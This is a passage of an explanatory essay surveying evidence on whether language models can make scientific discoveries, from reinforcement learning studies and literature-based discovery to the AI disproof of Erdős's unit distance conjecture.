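| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

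A company that can run a model a thousand times can easily get an idea in the top row, but an idea in the bottom row almost never appears, so for practical purposes the critics are right about it. Nobody knows which row the next conceptual breakthrough belongs in. The probability also depends on what is in the model's context, so an agent that has already gathered the right results may be much more likely to reach an idea than the same model without them.

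Checking intermediate steps can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs to solve a problem. Suppose a solution needs ten steps in sequence and the model finds each one with probability 1 in 10. It will produce the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If a verifier can confirm each step before the model tries the next, the model needs ten attempts per step on average, or about a hundred in total. Mathematicians get this benefit when they split a proof into lemmas. A conceptual change may not divide into steps that can be checked separately, and a faulty check can be worse than none, as when one led Einstein to reject his nearly correct gravitational equations.

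A verifier must also recognise a good idea when it appears. Suppose a good idea turns up once in a million attempts, and the verifier never misses it but wrongly approves one bad idea in a thousand. After a million attempts, someone must check about a thousand approved ideas to find the good one. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean makes such errors extremely rare, but a laboratory can't test a million hypotheses.

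In *Large Discovery Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) try to ration these expensive tests. They point out that the probability a model assigns to a molecule or protein is a poor guide to how well it will work, so they pair a language model that proposes candidates with a statistical model that estimates each candidate's value and the uncertainty of that estimate. In an antibody design task, after 200 evaluations, the candidates this system found had an average binding energy 18.2% lower (lower is better) than those from a language model reflecting on its own results. But the method still needs a quantity to improve, and they acknowledge that their definition of discovery leaves out problems for which nobody can yet specify the search space, the objective or the test.

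### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning (RL) helped AlphaGo find moves that were unlikely given the human games it learned from. It is less clear whether RL does the same for language models. Researchers test this by comparing a model before RL, called the base model, with the same model afterwards. If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, the original training text still limits what the model can do.

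Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) did better than their base models when each had one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of math problems, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RL-trained counterpart at 128 attempts. In another experiment, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while success within 256 attempts fell.

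Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so Yue and colleagues checked its reasoning. For 24 of 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, they found valid reasoning at least once. They concluded that the RL-trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models. Training a small model on a stronger model's worked solutions did expand the range of problems it could solve, but the methods it learned were new only to the small model. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current RL methods, and suggest that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might change the result.

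*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this view with a smaller test. It examined 29 grade-school problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next word, but got right after reinforcement learning. When the base model sampled its answers instead, it solved each problem within 64 attempts. But a single sampled answer was right 23.5% of the time, so these problems weren't far beyond the model.

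In other experiments, RL taught models to combine skills in ways they had not managed before. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes one in which researchers taught a model two functions, *f* and *g*, separately, without showing it the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)). The model then learned the combination through RL. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model that had learned the component skills before RL did much better than its pre-RL version, even when both had 512 attempts. When the model lacked sufficient component skills, its pre-RL version caught up within 32 attempts.

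The combinations can also go beyond those in the RL training data. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used RL to train a model on a game in which players combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The model then handled games with more numbers than those it had trained on, and built expressions with new structures. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of chained problems and tested them on chains of three. Its smallest model reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% with ordinary RL.

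The evidence that RL expands what tool-using agents can do is weaker than presented. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. After RL, the agent solved five questions that the base agent never solved, and lost one. But on 100 mathematics problems that the training didn't cover, it gained three and lost three, which gives a rough idea of how much these counts vary by chance. Zhai and colleagues also found that RL worked by changing how often the agent used strategies the base model already had.

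Qu reconciles many of these results by considering how often the base model already produces complete solutions and whether it can carry out each component step. If it can do both, RL makes success more frequent. If it can carry out the steps but rarely combines them, RL may teach the combination, but only if the model produces a complete solution often enough during training to earn a reward. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions performed every step reliably but learned nothing from RL because they never produced a full solution. A modest amount of training on worked examples that combined the steps fixed this.

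Qu also notes that it is impossible to distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one with a finite number of samples. This makes the dispute partly a matter of degree. If RL raises the probability of a solution from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10, it has technically only amplified a solution the model could already produce, but the model can now solve a problem that nobody would ever have seen it solve without RL.

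*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this question most directly, with mathematical problems based on Boden's three kinds of creativity. The researchers trained open models with reinforcement learning on one set of problems and tested them on another. The models improved clearly on harder problems of the same type, but only a little on problems that required combining two separately learned skills. They barely improved when the familiar method worked poorly and they had to switch to another. In one example, the training problems encouraged the model to count words by listing cases, while the test problem called for counting everything and subtracting the excess.

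That is a weakness, but the test measured whether a model could drop one known method for another, not whether it could invent a new concept. Counting by subtraction is centuries old and appears in combinatorics textbooks. The models tested were also from 2025 and much less capable than the systems behind the mathematical results of 2026.

Even on the most favourable reading, none of these studies shows RL producing a new concept. A model that learns *f*(*g*(*x*)) from *f* and *g* has recombined two skills, and every problem in these experiments had an answer the researchers could check. RL does seem able to take a model beyond the combinations in its training text. We don't know how far, partly because these experiments did not test the largest systems.

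### The monofact study

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, look for the limit on LLMs' capacity for discovery in their training data. They begin with an old statistical estimate of how much remains unseen. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird is from an unrecorded species is about 20%. The equivalent for training data is the *monofact rate*, the number of facts that occur exactly once divided by the number of documents.

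Earlier theorists had used this rate to show that a well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things are true, must produce a certain amount of falsehood. Uzunoglu and colleagues observe that discoveries come from the same unseen territory. They add a "frontier" of candidates that the data make plausible without settling, each with a probability of being true between α and β. Their upper limit on the expected probability that an output is a discovery is

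β × (μ + calibration error + a sampling term)

where μ is the monofact rate and the sampling term shrinks as the training set grows. They also derive a lower limit, which rises with the monofact rate but falls if the model wastes its guesses on implausible candidates. Discoveries come with errors in this account. If every frontier candidate has a 1 in 10 chance of being true, the model will produce about nine false candidates for each true one.

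Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the theory in two fields. In materials science, a model received a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and a description of a crystal structure, and had to name the exact formula. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 version. In genomics, the model had to propose one change to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would produce specified levels of activity in three cell types. The researchers built training sets of equal size, with the share of monofacts varying from 0% to 100% across the sets. In the materials science experiment, a monofact was an example whose set of elements occurred only once.

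More monofacts led to more discoveries in both fields and for both of the open models they tested, whether the models had one attempt or sixteen and whether they did more or less reasoning. False answers also increased in a test on held-out materials from the older database. The effect persisted when they varied the monofact rate but kept the number of different element sets constant, so variety alone did not explain it. But it disappeared when they trained the model on the same examples three or five times, which made its probabilities less accurate. Monofacts from genomics tended to help with materials only when the training also included examples from materials science.

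These results contradict the claim that a model can only repeat or rearrange known facts in obvious ways, since the models named real materials that were absent from their training data. But "discovery" here means an exact match with a recorded answer, so a different material that met the requirements equally well would have counted as a failure. The genomics answers were also new only to the model, because they came from the same dataset as the training examples. Uzunoglu and colleagues add that α and β are hard to estimate in practice, so nobody can yet use the formula to predict how much a given model will discover.

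More importantly, the researchers fixed the form of every answer in advance. A new chemical formula is a new point in a space that chemists have already described. The study therefore gives good evidence that models can explore beyond their data, but it can't show whether they could produce something like Kekulé's ring, which changed how chemists described that space.

### Do breakthroughs lie outside recombination?

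Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the most detailed case for a limit on language models in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He thinks they have mastered induction, which finds general rules in data, and are rapidly gaining deduction, which works out what follows from given premises. He argues that they lack abduction, the leap to a new explanatory hypothesis.

Zahavy's example is general relativity. He argues that induction could not have produced it because there was hardly any error to learn from. Experimenters had confirmed the equality of inertial and gravitational mass to about one part in a billion, and Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly. A system that only reduced its prediction errors would have made few errors using Newton's theory, and might have explained Mercury's orbit by adding an unseen planet. Einstein could not have deduced the equivalence principle either,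 because it was one of his premises. Zahavy thinks it came from imagining the sensation of falling, which a system confined to text can't do. He suggests that AI might do this in simulated worlds where it can intervene, for example by cutting the cable of an imaginary lift.

However, Zahavy concedes that a current model, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly derive the rest of the theory and find the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. He also accepts that AI could notice the conflict between Maxwell's electromagnetism and Newton's mechanics, much as it finds a bug in a program. That conflict was a sign that something was wrong, even though it didn't show up as an error in the data. An agent asked to resolve it would have a goal that did not come from the training loss.

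Zahavy's account of abduction is also too broad to support his conclusion on its own. A doctor who infers measles from a rash is reasoning abductively about a disease she already knows, and language models can make inferences like that. Zahavy says that the ARC puzzles, in which a solver must infer a hidden rule from two to five examples, also require an abductive leap. His case therefore depends on his claim that physical imagination must come first. The evidence for this is mainly Einstein's account of his own thinking, and introspective reports are hard to check. Most people who understand the equivalence principle learned it from a few sentences about a lift, so text can convey the idea, but this doesn't prove that text is enough to come up with it.

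Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of the leap, but his argument doesn't establish a claim that strong. He relies partly on 2024 studies in which models struggled with basic arithmetic, which are weak evidence about models that now help prove famous theorems. He does show that doing well at prediction and proof doesn't guarantee that a system will choose good premises.

His own history also counts against the idea that breakthroughs can't be combinations of existing ideas. Einstein took from Ernst Mach the suspicion that unaccelerated observers have no special status, from Maxwell the model of a field theory, and from Riemann the geometry. Wolf's examples are similar. For instance, Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier adapted CRISPR, a known bacterial defence system, for gene editing. If these are breakthroughs, a system that recombines existing ideas well enough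 could in principle produce one.

Wolf also wrote in 2025 that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts. That stopped being true when a model used algebraic number theory to disprove Erdős's conjecture. But in mathematics, Wolf wanted a connection between fields to open a new area of research, and the model was still answering Erdős's question.

The critics' best remaining argument is that a model can generate many possible premises, but someone or something has to pick out the few that deserve years of work. No tool can check that choice the way Lean checks a proof. In 1907 no available measurement favoured Einstein's principle over a modest repair of Newton's formula, and astronomers did not confirm that the Sun bends starlight by the predicted amount until 1919.

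## How do machines find connections between fields?

Information scientists faced this problem of choice long before language models existed. In 1986 Don Swanson, of the University of Chicago's library school, proposed a treatment for a circulatory disorder after comparing the titles of medical papers. His work started a field called literature-based discovery, which looks for conclusions that published papers imply when taken together but that nobody has drawn.

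### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Swanson's rule was that if one group of papers links A to B, and another links B to C, someone should test whether A and C are connected. His A was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes small blood vessels in the fingers and toes clamp shut. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, describes how Swanson searched for Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells. He then searched the literature on those blood factors for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds a further link, platelet clumping, which was high in Raynaud's patients and which fish oil reduced.

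The direction of each link matters. Raynaud's patients had high blood viscosity and fish oil lowered it, so fish oil might help. A food that raised viscosity would also have fitted the A–B–C pattern, but it would have suggested a possible cause of Raynaud's rather than a treatment.

*EpiphaNet* calls this the open mode of discovery, because Swanson began with A and had to find C. In the closed mode, a researcher already suspects that A and C are connected and looks for a B to explain the connection. The open mode is a form of abduction, since it ends in a new hypothesis. Swanson didn't need anything like Einstein's imagined fall to reach his hypothesis, which is some evidence against Zahavy's view that physical imagination has to come first.

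In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues at Albany Medical College reported a double-blind trial with 32 patients. Patients took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and the researchers measured how long cooling took to stop blood flow in a finger. After six weeks, the median time in the fish oil group had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Among patients who had Raynaud's without an underlying disease, the researchers could no longer induce an attack in five of the eleven on fish oil, compared with one of the nine on olive oil. Patients with an underlying disease did not benefit.

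Swanson cited an early report of this trial as support for his method in a letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge* (1989). The trial supports his hypothesis, but it was small, and EBSCO's *Natural treatments for Raynaud's phenomenon* still describes the evidence for supplements, including fish oil, as preliminary. The trial is weaker evidence for his method, because the doctors may have had the idea independently. Its abstract doesn't mention Swanson, and gives the effect of these fatty acids on blood vessels when blood supply is short as the reason for the experiment.

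*Hypotheses generation as supervised link discovery with automated class labeling* recounts that Swanson later proposed other connections, including one between magnesium and migraine. According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, his successors almost always tested their programs by checking whether they could reproduce his earliest findings. A researcher who knows the answer can keep adjusting a program until it finds the link to fish oil, so success on such a test is weak evidence of how well the program would do on a disease nobody has solved.

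### Why choosing is harder than generating

Suppose a science has 100,000 concepts. They form about 5 billion pairs, which a computer can list in minutes. If one pair in a million is useful, there are 5,000 useful pairs. Now suppose a filter keeps all 5,000 but also passes 1% of the rest. That lets through about 50 million useless pairs, so only one approved pair in 10,000 is useful. A scientist who spent a minute on each approved pair would need more than 400 working years to review them all.

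For most of the approved pairs to be useful, the filter would have to pass fewer than one bad pair in a million. A second filter helps if it makes different mistakes. Two independent filters that each pass 1% of bad pairs would leave 500,000 of them, but two prompts to the same language model would probably make many of the same mistakes.

Swanson's linking step requires a B between A and C, but in practice this narrows the search very little. Wren (2004) explains why in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*. Wren built a network from 12.9 million records in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers. The network contained 112,805 diseases, drugs, genes and other items, with 10.9 million direct links between items that appeared in the same record. Some items were very common, such as "blood", which appeared in 17.5% of the records. A disease linked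 to even one such term is two steps away from most of the network, so almost everything becomes a candidate treatment.

Wren's remedy was to score each direct link by how much more often two terms appear together than chance would predict:

P<sub>AB</sub> / (P<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>B</sub>)

If two terms each appear in 10% of records, chance alone would put both in 1% of them. If they appear together in 4%, their score is 4, or four times the chance rate. For an indirect connection, Wren's best method took the lower of the two scores on each path from A through B to C. In three test cases, this method tended to rank specific connections above vague ones, and it did so better than simple counts of shared terms. But a specific connection can still be useless, and Wren chose between his methods by how well their scores matched associations scientists already knew.

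### What language models add

Wren's counts record that two terms appear together but not how they are related. A language model can read that fish oil *lowers* blood viscosity and work out what that implies for a patient whose blood viscosity is high. This rules out many bad candidates that a word count would keep.

Systems that use language models to look for new ideas usually begin by retrieving related papers or passages. The software converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetches the texts whose numbers are closest to those for the problem. This favours papers from the same field, because they use the same words, so finding distant connections requires an extra step, such as restating the problem without its specialist vocabulary. The model then writes many proposals in parallel, and another model, or another copy of the same one, ranks them, often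 by comparing them in pairs. Finally, the system checks the best proposals with whatever verifier the field has, or passes a shortlist to a person.

A model repeats itself when it is asked for ideas in separate requests. Artiles and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 separately for 300 combinations of ideas and got the equivalent of about 56 distinct ones, using a measure that discounts near-duplicates. Asking for them in batches removed much of the repetition, raising the count to about 198.

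People find ranking difficult too. In the same study, 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise compared pairs of short research reports. Any two experts agreed on which report was better only 58% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. An AI judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with individual experts 68% of the time. The AI judge looks respectable by comparison, but these results also mean that nobody can reliably filter research ideas of this kind, at least before someone tries them.

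### *The Alien Space of Science*

Artiles and colleagues built their own system to avoid the fashionable combinations that language models favour. The first version, from March 2026, used 7,339 papers about language models from three machine learning conferences, and worked as follows:

1. A language model condensed each paper to about two pages, keeping its methods and dropping most of the results.
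2. The model split each summary into "conceptual units", short statements of a technique or insight that make sense without the rest of the paper. There were 39,028 of these.
3. A clustering program grouped units that expressed the same idea in different words. This produced 2,457 "idea atoms", which served as the system's vocabulary.
4. A small neural network learned to predict which atoms appear together in a paper. The average log-probability it gave a combination was that combination's coherence score.
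5. A second network learned which atoms appear together in the work of a single author. A combination that this network found improbable was one that few researchers were in a position to think of.
6. The system generated 10,000 combinations, ranked them from most to least coherent and from least to most available, and kept the best 300 by 1/(60 + *r*<sub>C</sub>) + 1/(60 + *r*<sub>A</sub>), where *r*<sub>C</sub> and *r*<sub>A</sub> are the two ranks.
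7. A language model wrote up each surviving set of three atoms as a research idea.

The formula in step 6 gives higher scores to combinations that rank well on both lists. A combination ranked tenth on each scores 0.029, while one ranked first for coherence but 5,000th for unavailability scores 0.017.

The March evaluation compared these ideas with 300 each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and random selection. The language models repeatedly used a narrow set of atoms, while the new system covered far more. Its combinations also shared more atoms with the nearest real paper (1.66 out of three on average, against 1.01 for random ones), which Artiles and colleagues took as a sign of coherence. That test favours their system because they had trained it to imitate the atom combinations in those same papers. No human had yet rated the ideas.

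A larger version later in the year used 16,068 papers and included a harder test. Artiles and colleagues trained the system only on papers published before 2025 and had it rank all 1,143,135 possible triples from a smaller vocabulary of 191 atoms. They then checked its top 10,000 against the 2,424 triples that appeared in papers from 2025. Ranking by coherence alone, the system found 762 of them, compared with about 21 expected by chance. But 733 of those were triples whose atoms had already appeared together in an earlier paper. Of the 1,411 triples that were new, it found 29, compared with 12 expected by chance. Giving too much weight to unavailability reduced this total to zero, but giving it some weight raised the total to 40, so the system can predict new combinations, though only about three times as well as chance.

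In the larger study, people also rated ten ideas from each method. An AI research pipeline then ran experiments on the same ideas and wrote reports, which GPT-5.5 ranked.

| Who chose the three atoms | Human rating of the idea | Average rank after experiments (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The new system | 4.03 | 0.633 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.03 | 0.574 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.68 | 0.495 |
| Random selection | 3.75 | 0.295 |

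Before the experiments, people rated random combinations slightly above Gemini's. Claude had written up every combination as a proposal, and a fluent writer can probably make almost any three techniques sound like a plan. After the experiments, the random combinations fell well behind. The results are rough because each method had only ten ideas, but they suggest that reading proposals is a poor way to choose between them. Two members of the team co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools, so an independent replication would be valuable.

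Two of the system's limits matter more for conceptual breakthroughs. It was applied to only one field, so it has not been shown to connect distant ones. It can also only combine atoms extracted from existing papers, as Artiles and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot produce a concept the field lacks. It might even miss a breakthrough made of familiar parts, such as Einstein's 1907 idea, because it penalises familiar combinations.

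### Novelty and usefulness

In *Combinatorial Creativity*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well a model combines ideas, using a test that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of the results. They represented concepts as points in a network, joined by links that are each labeled with a letter for a type of relation. A prompt names two points, along with letters the answer must use and letters it must avoid. The model has to produce a path between the points from memory, having seen only individual links in training.

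They scored the novelty of a path *P* as

N(P) = α<sub>h</sub>h + α<sub>r</sub>S(P)

where *h* is the number of steps, *S* is the average surprise of the letters used, and the α terms are adjustable weights. A letter on half of the links has a surprise of −log(1/2), about 0.7, and a letter on one link in twenty has about 3.0. Long paths through rare relations therefore score highest. The utility of a path is zero if it breaks any rule, and otherwise grows with the number of rules it had to satisfy. A model's creativity is the average of novelty multiplied by utility, so a wild but invalid path earns nothing.

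Schapiro and colleagues trained models with about 1 million, 10 million and 100 million weights. Creativity rose with model size and longer training. For a fixed number of weights, it peaked at a certain number of layers, about eight for the largest models, and was lower in deeper, narrower networks. The smaller models failed mostly by using points or links that did not exist. In the largest models, these errors were much rarer, and paths that were invalid in other ways were nearly as common.

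At every size, novelty fell as the number of rules increased. Schapiro and colleagues think this may explain why language models propose research ideas that sound original but prove impractical. In their analogy, a forbidden letter stands for an unrealistic assumption and a required letter for a proper comparison with earlier methods. They suggest that the trade-off between novelty and satisfying the rules is fundamental to current models and casts doubt on their long-term creative potential.

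That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. Each extra rule removes acceptable paths, so one would expect any solver, including a person, to lose some novelty. The models were also tiny by current standards and trained on artificial data, as Schapiro and colleagues note. The experiment shows that greater usefulness comes with less novelty, but not that language models lose more novelty than people do.

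*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) compared full-sized models' scores on several creativity tests with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Scores on Kombine, which asks models to find analogies between unrelated things and blend them into new concepts, had a correlation of 0.61 with exam scores. For LiveIdeaBench, which asks for a research idea based on one keyword, the correlation was 0.18. Models that are better in general therefore tend to be better at blending concepts, but they may not be better at producing research ideas. The low correlation could also mean that LiveIdeaBench measures research ideas badly, given how little the experts above agreed about them.

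### Patel's question and Gwern's answer

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, asked why language models that remember so much had made so few new connections. The question is a good one because Swanson found the fish oil connection from the titles of papers, and a model trained on both literatures ought to be able to find many more. AI companies were already claiming some progress. RAND quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying in April 2025 that top scientists credited the company's new models with useful novel ideas. But no well-known example had settled the matter.

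In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen suggested that models don't search the knowledge they have for connections. He pointed to two differences between models and researchers. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it can't learn from its own thoughts, and he knew of no one with comparable amnesia who had produced major original work. A model also does nothing between prompts, whereas people's minds wander and they sometimes notice a connection they weren't looking for.

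Gwern proposed a "day-dreaming loop" in which a program picks two stored facts at random and asks a model for a connection that isn't obvious. A second prompt asks a model to act as a critic and score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program stores good results and can use them in later pairs. This can produce useful combinations of three facts without a separate search, because a stored connection between two facts can later be paired with a third. Gwern guessed that the loop might cost up to twenty times as much as ordinary use, and that few customers would pay for it.

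The critic is probably the greater difficulty. With 100,000 facts and a critic that wrongly approves 1% of bad pairs, one full pass would add about 500 bad entries to the store for every original fact, and later passes would mostly combine mistakes with each other. Gwern recognized part of this problem and wondered whether a more reliable judge should review ideas before the program saves them.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke considered other explanations. Models might have needed to do physical experiments, but that would not explain why they had made so little progress in mathematics. Or nobody may have built the right software around the models to help them develop ideas. This explanation has held up well, since teams of agents produced several of the mathematical results of 2026.

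The new results have answered Patel's question in its original form, because the disproof of Erdős's conjecture relied on the kind of connection he was asking for. People don't seem to have supplied the connections in the prompts. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reports in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that many discoveries appear to have come from generic prompts with no expertise about the particular problem.

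These results support only part of Gwern's answer. He was right that models needed to search more, and companies found connections once they paid for long searches. His point about fixed weights looks weaker, because an agent can record its results and build on them during a run without changing its weights. The famous results also don't test daydreaming, because someone had asked the model about a particular problem, which makes the task far easier. Among 100,000 concepts, naming one cuts the possible pairs from about 5 billion to 99,999, and in mathematics a proof checker then rejects nearly all the false connections. A model searching without an assigned problem would have neither advantage.

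A commenter on *LLM Daydreaming* at the web forum LessWrong suggested asking whether a model working alone can generate and recognise real scientific insights as often as human scientists do, rather than whether models have insights at all. The successes of 2026 alone can't answer this, because the rate of insight also depends on how many searches found nothing.

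## What did AI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture combine?

The unit distance result is the best-documented case so far of an AI system connecting two distant fields. OpenAI (2026) released the proof and an abridged record of the model's reasoning when it announced the result on 20 May 2026. At the same time, nine mathematicians published *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which contains a shorter proof and their individual opinions of the original. We can therefore say fairly exactly which ideas the model joined and what it added.

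### Counting pairs on a grid

Since we can shrink or enlarge any arrangement of points, Erdős's question about unit distances amounts to asking how often the same distance can occur among *n* points in a plane.

In a 10 by 10 grid of points, the number of pairs one unit apart depends on which distance is chosen as the unit. If the unit is the spacing between neighbours, each of the ten rows and ten columns contains nine pairs, for a total of 180. If the unit is √5, the length of a knight's move in chess (two steps one way and one step across), the total is 288, because the move can point along four different lines and there are 8 × 9 = 72 pairs for each. Away from the edges, each point then has eight partners instead of four.

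Number theory is relevant because the best distances are those whose squares can be written as a sum of two squares in many ways. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives the example of 65, which is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point can have 16 partners at distance √65. But longer steps are more likely to land outside the grid, so √65 yields only 144 pairs on the 10 by 10 grid.

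These coincidences come from the way some primes factor in the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole and *i* is the square root of −1. Each Gaussian integer is a grid point. Among the primes that factor are 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying one of these factors of 5 by one of these factors of 13 gives a step of length √65, such as (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i* or (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*. There are four such products, and rotating each by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° gives all 16 steps.

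Every additional prime of this kind doubles the number of partners. But the product of the first *k* of them is roughly *k*<sup>*k*</sup>, and the grid needs at least about that many points for the steps to fit. So *k* can't be much larger than log *n* / log log *n*, and the number of pairs comes to about

*n*<sup>1 + *c*/log log *n*</sup>

for some constant *c*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the pairs only barely outgrow the points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for any exponent above 1, even 1.001, the count should eventually stay below *n* raised to it. The best known upper limit, which Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved in 1984, is a constant times *n*<sup>4/3</sup>.

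Most mathematicians believed the conjecture. Nobody had improved on the grid in eighty years, and Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann had proved the equivalent statement for almost every other way of measuring distance in the plane.

### What the model built

Erdős's method is limited by the number of small primes. The model's proof, in OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, gets around this limit by replacing the Gaussian integers with larger number systems in which the same small primes split into more factors.

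These systems are number fields, and the degree of a field is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. A Gaussian number takes two. In a field of degree 2*f*, one suitable prime can split into *f* pairs of factors, so a single prime can supply as many either-or choices as Erdős got from a long list of ever larger ones. The construction, in the simplified form that Alon and colleagues give, works as follows:

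1. The whole numbers of such a field, suitably scaled, form a grid in a space with *f* complex coordinates. Keep the grid points whose coordinates all lie within a fixed window, then read off one coordinate of each. Since a complex number is a point in the plane, this gives a planar set.
2. Look for grid steps of absolute value 1. In the type of field the model chose, a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has it in every coordinate. Such a step moves a point exactly one unit in the plane and only one unit in the hidden coordinates, so it rarely leaves the window.
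3. Produce many of these steps by choosing factors, as with 5 and 13. In larger fields a choice may yield only an "ideal", a set of numbers that stands in for a missing factor. Ideals fall into *h* classes, so among *N* choices at least *N*/*h* share a class, and comparing those with each other yields actual numbers.
4. Make *f* larger and larger while keeping *h* and the spacing of the grid under control. Both depend on the field's discriminant, which usually grows too fast.

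For the last step, the model used infinite class field towers, which are sequences of ever larger fields, each containing the one before. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that some towers go on forever while the discriminant grows only at a manageable rate. Their criterion says that a group of symmetries attached to the tower is infinite if it has *d* generators and at most *d*²/4 relations between them. In the example in *Remarks*, the group has five generators and at most six relations, which is below the limit of 25/4, or 6.25, so the tower never stops. One of the six relations forces the prime 101 to split completely at every level.

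At each level, the planar set has *n* points, where *n* is at most *A*<sup>*f*</sup>, and at least *B*<sup>*f*</sup> unit pairs per point. *A* and *B* are fixed numbers, and *B* is greater than 1. If δ = log *B* / log *A*, the set has at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> unit pairs. Since δ does not shrink as *n* grows, the conjecture is false.

Most of these techniques were old. Number theorists had used infinite towers to construct error-correcting codes and dense sphere packings. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about ideal classes for another purpose, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built towers in which chosen primes keep splitting. The new step was to approach a problem about the plane by holding the primes and the window fixed and letting the degree of the field grow.

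Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, explains in *Remarks* why people were unlikely to try this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one richer field and take larger and larger pieces of it. That gives exactly Erdős's bound whichever field you pick, so an expert who tried it would conclude that the choice of field doesn't matter. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using a family of fields whose degree stayed bounded. He had also thought of letting the degree increase, but he describes that as "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

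### How the model found it

OpenAI was testing a new general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. According to cuberoot.me, a personal site that summarises the proof's statement on AI use, another AI system wrote the problem statement and an automated grader marked the solution correct before any human researcher looked at it. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) credits Lijie Chen with running the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney with verifying the proof. People then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition.

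Even the abridged reasoning runs to more than 75,000 words, according to a Chinese news report by 南 (2026), *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动*. In one passage OpenAI released, the model considers modern theorems about how often points and circles can meet, notes that they give exponents like 4/3 or 3/2 rather than 1, and starts looking for counterexamples. Elsewhere it notes that the best arrangements can always use algebraic numbers, though perhaps of very high degree, and suggests that this degree might be "a source of possible counterexamples". Arul Shankar, another of the nine, found that the model spent most of its reasoning trying to disprove the conjecture. It ran through ideas quickly until it reached the crucial one, then worked that one out methodically.

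Nobody told the model which field to look in or which answer to expect, though it did have a precisely stated problem. Luck or persistence also helped. Understanding AI reports that in OpenAI's later tests, the model succeeded in only about half of its runs at the largest computing budget. That rate is for one problem, which OpenAI already knew the model could solve. The announcement gives no figure for the whole collection of problems, and Melanie Matchett Wood warns in *Remarks* that the result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

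### Earlier claims about Erdős problems

Mathematicians had reason to be wary, because in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems when it had only found solutions that other people had already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, publicly criticised the claim. He had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of those papers.

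The January 2026 results were stronger. Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto and a friend used GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's Aristotle system to produce what Understanding AI describes as the first autonomous solution of an Erdős problem. But on a list like Bloom's, "open" means only that nobody has reported a solution, so anyone claiming a new solution still has to search the literature. Many of the problems were also fairly easy and had received little attention.

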